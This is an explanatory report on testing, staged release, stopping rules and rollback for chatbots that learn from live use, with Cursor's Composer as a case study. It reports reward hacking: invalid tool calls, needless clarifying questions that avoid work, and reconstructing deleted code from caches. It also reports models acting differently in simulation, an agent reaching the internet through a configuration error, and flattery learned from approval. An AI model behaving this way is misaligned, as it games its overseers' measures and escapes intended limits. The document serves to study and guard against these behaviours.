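Cursor has published accounts of its fixed tests and live comparisons, but these don't cover stopping rules or trials on copied traffic. Much of the procedure below is therefore based on arithmetic and general software practice, not trials with chatbots.

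### Testing before users see any replies

With fixed tests, every version answers the same questions. The tests should cover every serious fault the team has found, so that a later update can't bring one back unnoticed. Cursor builds its test suite from its own engineers' requests, paired with the code they eventually kept (Jain, 2026, *How we compare model quality in Cursor*). It replaces tasks every few months as people's work changes. Scores from different editions of the suite aren't comparable, so a team that changes its tests also has to run the old model on the new ones.

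A model can behave differently in testing than in use. Federico Cassano of Cursor says in *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks*, Sequoia Capital's interview with Cursor and one of its suppliers, that models can sometimes tell a simulated coding environment from a real one and use tricks in the simulation to earn more reward. A chatbot might similarly give careful answers only to messages that look like test questions.

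Testing every few hours creates further problems. Suppose a test catches a fault 80% of the time. If the team responds to each failed test by training a little more and retesting, without fixing the cause, the fault has a 49% chance of getting through within three attempts. Small increases in unwanted replies can also add up. If each version produces 2% more of them than the one before, no single comparison will detect the change, but the rate doubles after 35 versions, or about a week at one version every five hours. The team should therefore compare each new version with a fixed version from months ago as well as with its predecessor.

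In the second stage, the program sends copies of users' messages to the new version and stores its replies, while users continue to receive the old version's replies. Reviewers can then compare the two versions' answers to the same message. If training had raised the share of flattering café replies from 25% to 40%, reviewers would usually detect the increase by checking each version's answers to about 150 café questions, provided they count flattery as a fault.

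A trial like this can't follow a conversation very far. The new version might ask how much the user can afford to lose, but the next copied message answers whatever the old version asked. The program also has to replace any tools with simulated ones, or a chatbot that books restaurant tables will book each one twice. Training away from users does not by itself isolate a model that has tools. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (The Straits Times, 2026) describes how, in September 2026, an agent in an OpenAI training run used a configuration error to reach the internet.

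### Releasing to a few users and comparing versions

Releasing a new version to a small share of users first limits the damage from whatever the earlier stages missed. Suppose a new version doubles the rate of inappropriate replies from 0.6%, roughly BlenderBot 3's rate in standard conversations, to 1.2%. At BlenderBot 3's traffic, sending it to everyone for three days would cause about 470 extra inappropriate replies, while sending it to 5% of users would cause about 24.

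The program should assign people, not individual messages, to a version, so that nobody switches models in the middle of a conversation. Both versions need to stay frozen until the comparison ends. If the new version keeps learning, the result will reflect a mixture of models, and the team may release one it hardly tested.

RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an attempt to reproduce Cursor's method with open software. It recommends releasing a new model first to users who have opted in to experiments, then running a randomised comparison to check that people accept more of its suggestions. RLinf's own experiment used another language model instead of users to judge the code. The average score it gave the trained model's code rose from 4.5 to 6.9 out of 10, but this doesn't show what programmers would have accepted.

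To work out in advance how many replies to label, the team can use a slightly more exact form of the earlier sample-size formula. If the old version's rate is $p_1$ and the new one's is $p_2$, the number of labelled replies for each version is approximately

$$n = \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

The 1.96 and 0.84 again stand for a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. For a rise from 0.6% to 1.2%, the term in square brackets is 0.0178 and the denominator is 0.000036, which gives about 3,900. The last column below shows how long a release to 5% of BlenderBot 3's users would take to produce that many replies:

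| Old rate | New rate | Labelled replies per version | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 1.2% | 3,900 | 3 days |
| 0.6% | 0.7% | 101,000 | 11 weeks |
| 1 in 100,000 | 2 in 100,000 | 2.4 million | 5 years |

Trials need more labelled replies when messages in the same conversation are similar. BlenderBot 3 sent about 12 messages per conversation. At that rate, if the correlation between messages in a conversation is 0.05, the first trial needs about 6,000 labelled replies instead of 3,900.

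A small release can catch common faults but will usually miss rare, severe ones. If the new version gives dangerous medical advice twice in every 100,000 replies, a trial of 3,900 replies has only a 7.5% chance of including even one such reply. Even if a trial of that size finds no dangerous replies, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 1,300.

Labelling 2.4 million replies by hand is impractical, but a classifier could pick out the suspicious ones. If it wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe replies, people would have to read about 2,400 false alarms for each version, plus whichever of the 24 to 48 dangerous replies it caught. The model would still have to write all 2.4 million replies, and collecting enough user messages for it to answer would take three months, even if the team copied every message sent to BlenderBot 3.

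Rare faults are easier to find by testing the kinds of messages likely to cause them. Suppose one message in 1,000 is about stopping a prescribed medicine, and the model answers 1% of those dangerously, which is one reply in 100,000 overall. If the team tests only these messages, it needs about 2,300 replies per version to detect a doubling in the rate of dangerous answers, a thousandth of the number it would need from random traffic. It can do this in the first stage, before any patient sees a reply, but only for dangers that somebody has thought of.

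### Deciding in advance when to stop

Once a release has begun, people who have worked on it for weeks may be tempted to explain away a bad result. With the withdrawn GPT-4o update, for example, good user ratings outweighed some expert testers' unease. The team should therefore write its stopping rules before the small release begins and decide who will apply them, preferably someone who didn't build the new version. Rules for a chatbot like BlenderBot 3 might be:

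| What the team observes | What it does |
|---|---|
| One reply that a reviewer confirms as severe, such as encouragement to self-harm | Withdraws the version immediately |
| At least 12 inappropriate replies among the first 1,000 labelled | Withdraws the version |
| Approval rises but a separate quality score falls | Stops widening the release while people read conversations |
| The output filter blocks twice as many drafts as before | Stops widening the release and examines the drafts |
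| Labels or monitoring data stop arriving | Returns to the old version until they resume |

The threshold of 12 is based on the old rate of 0.6%, which would produce an average of six inappropriate replies per 1,000. A version that is no worse has about a 2% chance of reaching 12 and being withdrawn unnecessarily. A version with twice the old rate has a 54% chance of being caught this early, and one with three times the old rate has a 95% chance. The team can therefore use the first 1,000 labels to catch large increases early, but it needs all 3,900 to detect a doubling reliably.

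A single severe reply doesn't prove that the new version is worse, because the old one may have the same fault. The reviewer should send the same conversation to the old version several times. If the old version gives similar advice, restoring it won't protect users, and the team needs to change the output filter as well.

The rules should also specify how often the team will check the results. If two versions are equally good and the team tests for a difference ten times during the trial, each time at the 5% level, it has about a 19% chance of wrongly finding one. The team can still stop early for harm, since a false alarm only delays an update. But it should wait until the planned end before claiming a benefit, because if it stops as soon as the new version looks significantly better, it may release one that is no improvement.

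Jain says Cursor looks for consistent movement across several measures instead of relying on one. For a chatbot, at least one measure should not depend on users' approval, because flattery can raise all the measures that do at the same time.

### Restoring an earlier version

Modern infrastructure can replace a model quickly. Dmytro Dzhulgakov of Fireworks, which provides computing infrastructure for Cursor, told Sequoia Capital that Cursor's Composer 2 model takes up about a terabyte but that each training step changes only some of its weights. Sending only the changes can cut the data by a factor of about 20. An update usually reaches a distant data centre in under a minute, and the server pauses for about 30 seconds to load it. Cursor uses the same system for live learning, and could presumably send an old version just as fast. By comparison, OpenAI took about 24 hours to restore the previous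 version of GPT-4o.

Deciding which version to restore can be difficult. The previous checkpoint may have the same fault, particularly if users took a week to report it and the team released 40 versions in that time. The team can write a test for the fault and run it on a checkpoint from the middle of that period, then keep halving the range. Six tests are enough to find where the fault began among 40 versions, if it persisted once it appeared. This works only if the team has kept the checkpoints, so it should store them for longer than a slow fault usually takes to be discovered.

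The faulty version's conversations can still cause problems after it is withdrawn. If the team restores the old café model but continues training on last week's thumbs-up for flattery, the model will learn to flatter again. The team should set those conversations aside and correct the reward before resuming training. Users may also have unfinished conversations or stored memories that contain the bad replies. A restored model that reads them may continue in the same style, so the program may have to remove them or start a new conversation.

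Replacing the model does not help someone who has already followed its bad advice. If the chatbot told a transplant patient to skip a dose, the team needs to contact that patient.

### Cursor's Tab and Composer

Cursor's coding assistant is the best-documented example in this report of live learning in a large commercial product. The evidence comes from the company's own posts and interviews. SpaceX bought Cursor in August 2026, and the product became Grok Build that November, according to Engadget's *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (2026). The results below predate the purchase.

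Cursor first used the method on Tab, its code-suggestion model. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain) reports that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day, so each training cycle of 1.5 to 2 hours covered about 25 to 33 million requests.

They explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If a programmer has a probability $p$ of accepting a suggestion, its expected reward is

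$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore gets more reward on average by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The actual reward also depended on the suggestion's length and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Assuming programmers did a similar amount of work, they accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so the improvement came almost entirely from showing fewer unwanted ones. If the old acceptance rate was 25%, rejected suggestions fell from 75 to about 54 for every 100 the old model would have made. A general chatbot can't improve in quite the same way, because someone who asks a question expects an answer.

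Composer, which edits code and runs commands on a user's instructions, was a harder case. In March 2026, Jackson and colleagues reported that each new checkpoint, released as often as every five hours, first had to pass regression tests, which check that an update hasn't made the model worse at tasks it could already do. They also compared versions of Composer 1.5 on live users:

| Measure | Change |
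|---|---|
| Composer's edit stays in the user's code | +2.28% |
| User sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Time taken to respond | −10.3% |

All three changes are improvements, but the post doesn't give the number of users, the original rates or the margins of error. It also doesn't specify whether the changes are relative or in percentage points. If 10% of requests had led to a dissatisfied follow-up, a relative fall of 3.13% would mean about three fewer dissatisfied follow-ups per 1,000 requests. Detecting a change that small would take about 142,000 requests per version, which may be easy for Cursor but would be slow for a small service. The faster responses could also account for some of the fall in dissatisfied follow-ups.

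Code is also easier to judge than conversation, partly because Cursor can check whether an edit is still there later. This check is imperfect, since an edit with a hidden security flaw may stay in place for years.

### How Composer gained reward without doing the work

Jackson and colleagues describe two faults. In the first, Composer, which uses tools to read files and run commands, learned to make invalid tool calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. This happened because the training program originally discarded any example with an invalid call.

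Training made broken calls more likely because it discarded the examples that contained them. A discarded example leaves the model's weights unchanged, just as a reward exactly equal to the baseline would. Suppose the baseline is 0.5 and Composer completes a certain difficult task 10% of the time, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. Genuine attempts receive an average reward of 0.1, which is below the baseline, so training makes them less likely. Broken calls aren't penalized, so some of the lost probability shifts to them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples.

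The second fault was that Composer asked clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, since code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Some of these questions were useful, but nothing in the reward discouraged unnecessary ones, and the share of responses with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed this through monitoring and changed the reward.

A reward that works for one product can fail in another from the same company. Tab's reward also gives 0 for doing nothing, and this had the effect Cursor wanted, because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But a programmer who asks Composer to fix a bug and gets an unnecessary question has lost time and still has the bug.

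### Whether users should have to expose reward hacking

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a bigger risk in live learning but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats simply gets a higher score. Real users want their work done and react badly when it isn't, so each attempted hack in effect becomes a bug report that helps Cursor improve its training.

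Part of this has some independent support. A simulated test can contain flaws that don't exist in the real product, and a model can learn to exploit them. Jain also reports that live comparisons catch code that an automatic grader marks as correct but that works less well for the programmer. More training against that grader would not reveal the difference.

But the two examples give the argument only limited support. Monitoring revealed the fall in editing, and the post doesn't explain how Cursor found the broken tool calls. Monitoring can also reveal reward hacking without exposing users to it. Cursor used monitoring tools to find it in simulated training for a later model, Composer 2.5. When asked to rebuild a deleted feature, the model in one case recovered part of the missing code from a leftover cache file, and in another decompiled a finished program to reconstruct what it needed.

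The argument also depends on users noticing the fault. They are likely to notice when Composer doesn't edit a file, but the café user who likes being flattered won't report anything. Jackson and colleagues write that if the reward captures what users want, raising it must improve the model. Reward hacking happens when the reward doesn't capture what users want.

Faults discovered this way have already affected users. During the two Composer faults, some people got a broken tool call or an unnecessary question instead of the work they had asked for, and Cursor hasn't published how many. Lost programming time is a modest harm, but if a companion chatbot learned a similar fault with people in distress, the first bug report might come only after someone had been hurt.

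Cursor and Fireworks acknowledge a version of this problem. In the interview with Sequoia Capital, Dzhulgakov says that a failed attempt in simulation wastes only computing time, while live learning amounts to A/B testing on users, who have a bad experience when the output is strange. Simulation also lets the model try the same task 16 or 128 times and learn from the differences, but a live request usually produces only one attempt. Cassano adds that live learning can't create a model from scratch, because people won't use a bad one and so won't provide feedback. Cursor therefore teaches reasoning and tool use in simulation and uses live learning to refine a model that is already good.

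That order also makes sense for a general chatbot. The team can look for reward hacking in simulation first, then on copied traffic, and rely on live users only for problems it can't find in those stages. When users wouldn't notice the harm from bad advice, live learning carries all of the risk but offers little of the benefit that Cursor describes.

### Sharing data and receiving experimental replies

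Meta limited BlenderBot 3 to adults. Shuster and colleagues report that before people talked to it, Meta showed them a page explaining the research and asked them to agree to terms that let the company release selected conversations to researchers after removing identifying information. Anyone who didn't want Meta to record a conversation could untick a box labelled "Share your anonymized conversation to help AI research".

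Letting users opt out of data collection can reduce what the team learns without reducing anyone's exposure to unwanted replies. Unticking the box protected a person's privacy, but the same model answered them, with the same chance of an insult, and the researchers learned nothing from the replies.

The choices large chatbot companies offer are also about data. In August 2025, Anthropic changed its consumer terms to let people with free and individual paid accounts choose whether it trained on their chats. OpenAI trained on chats from individual ChatGPT accounts unless the user switched this off. Neither choice lets a user refuse replies from a newly trained model.

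Agreeing to receive experimental replies is a separate decision from letting a company learn from your conversations. Someone may accept the second but not want to test a new checkpoint while asking about their savings, while someone else may enjoy trying new versions but want their conversations kept private. A team that takes consent seriously would offer a setting for each, label the trial version clearly and let people return to the stable one at any time. Cursor served Composer's new checkpoints through Auto, a setting in which the company chooses the model, and its account of live learning doesn't mention a separate request for consent.

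Asking for consent makes the trial less representative. People who volunteer for new versions are probably more enthusiastic and more tolerant of mistakes than other users, so a fault may look less serious in the trial than it will after the wider release. The team can partly correct for this by randomly assigning volunteers to the old or new version, which makes the comparison fair among volunteers, but they still differ from other users. The team should therefore apply the same stopping rules when it releases the version to everyone.

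Relying on volunteers also doesn't protect the people most at risk. Williams and colleagues' model learned to manipulate trusting simulated users, and real people who are as trusting may be especially willing to try a chatbot's latest version. An adults-only rule keeps out children who give their real age, but it doesn't protect an adult in a crisis.

If a classifier detects talk of self-harm, addiction or a medical emergency, the program can switch the user to a stable, tested model and leave the conversation out of live learning. The classifier will miss some people. Switching models partway through a conversation can also be jarring, but in these cases a change of tone is less dangerous than an untested reply.

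Excluding vulnerable users from the trial also means that the trial can't reveal faults that affect only them. Those faults would first appear in the wider release, when the team believed the version had passed. Before the wider release, clinicians and other specialists should test the new version on realistic conversations written for the purpose. The team can also test it on copies of real crisis conversations, without sending its replies to the users, if they have agreed to that use of their data. People in crisis should continue to receive the old version until the new one has passed both tests, even if everyone else has already switched.
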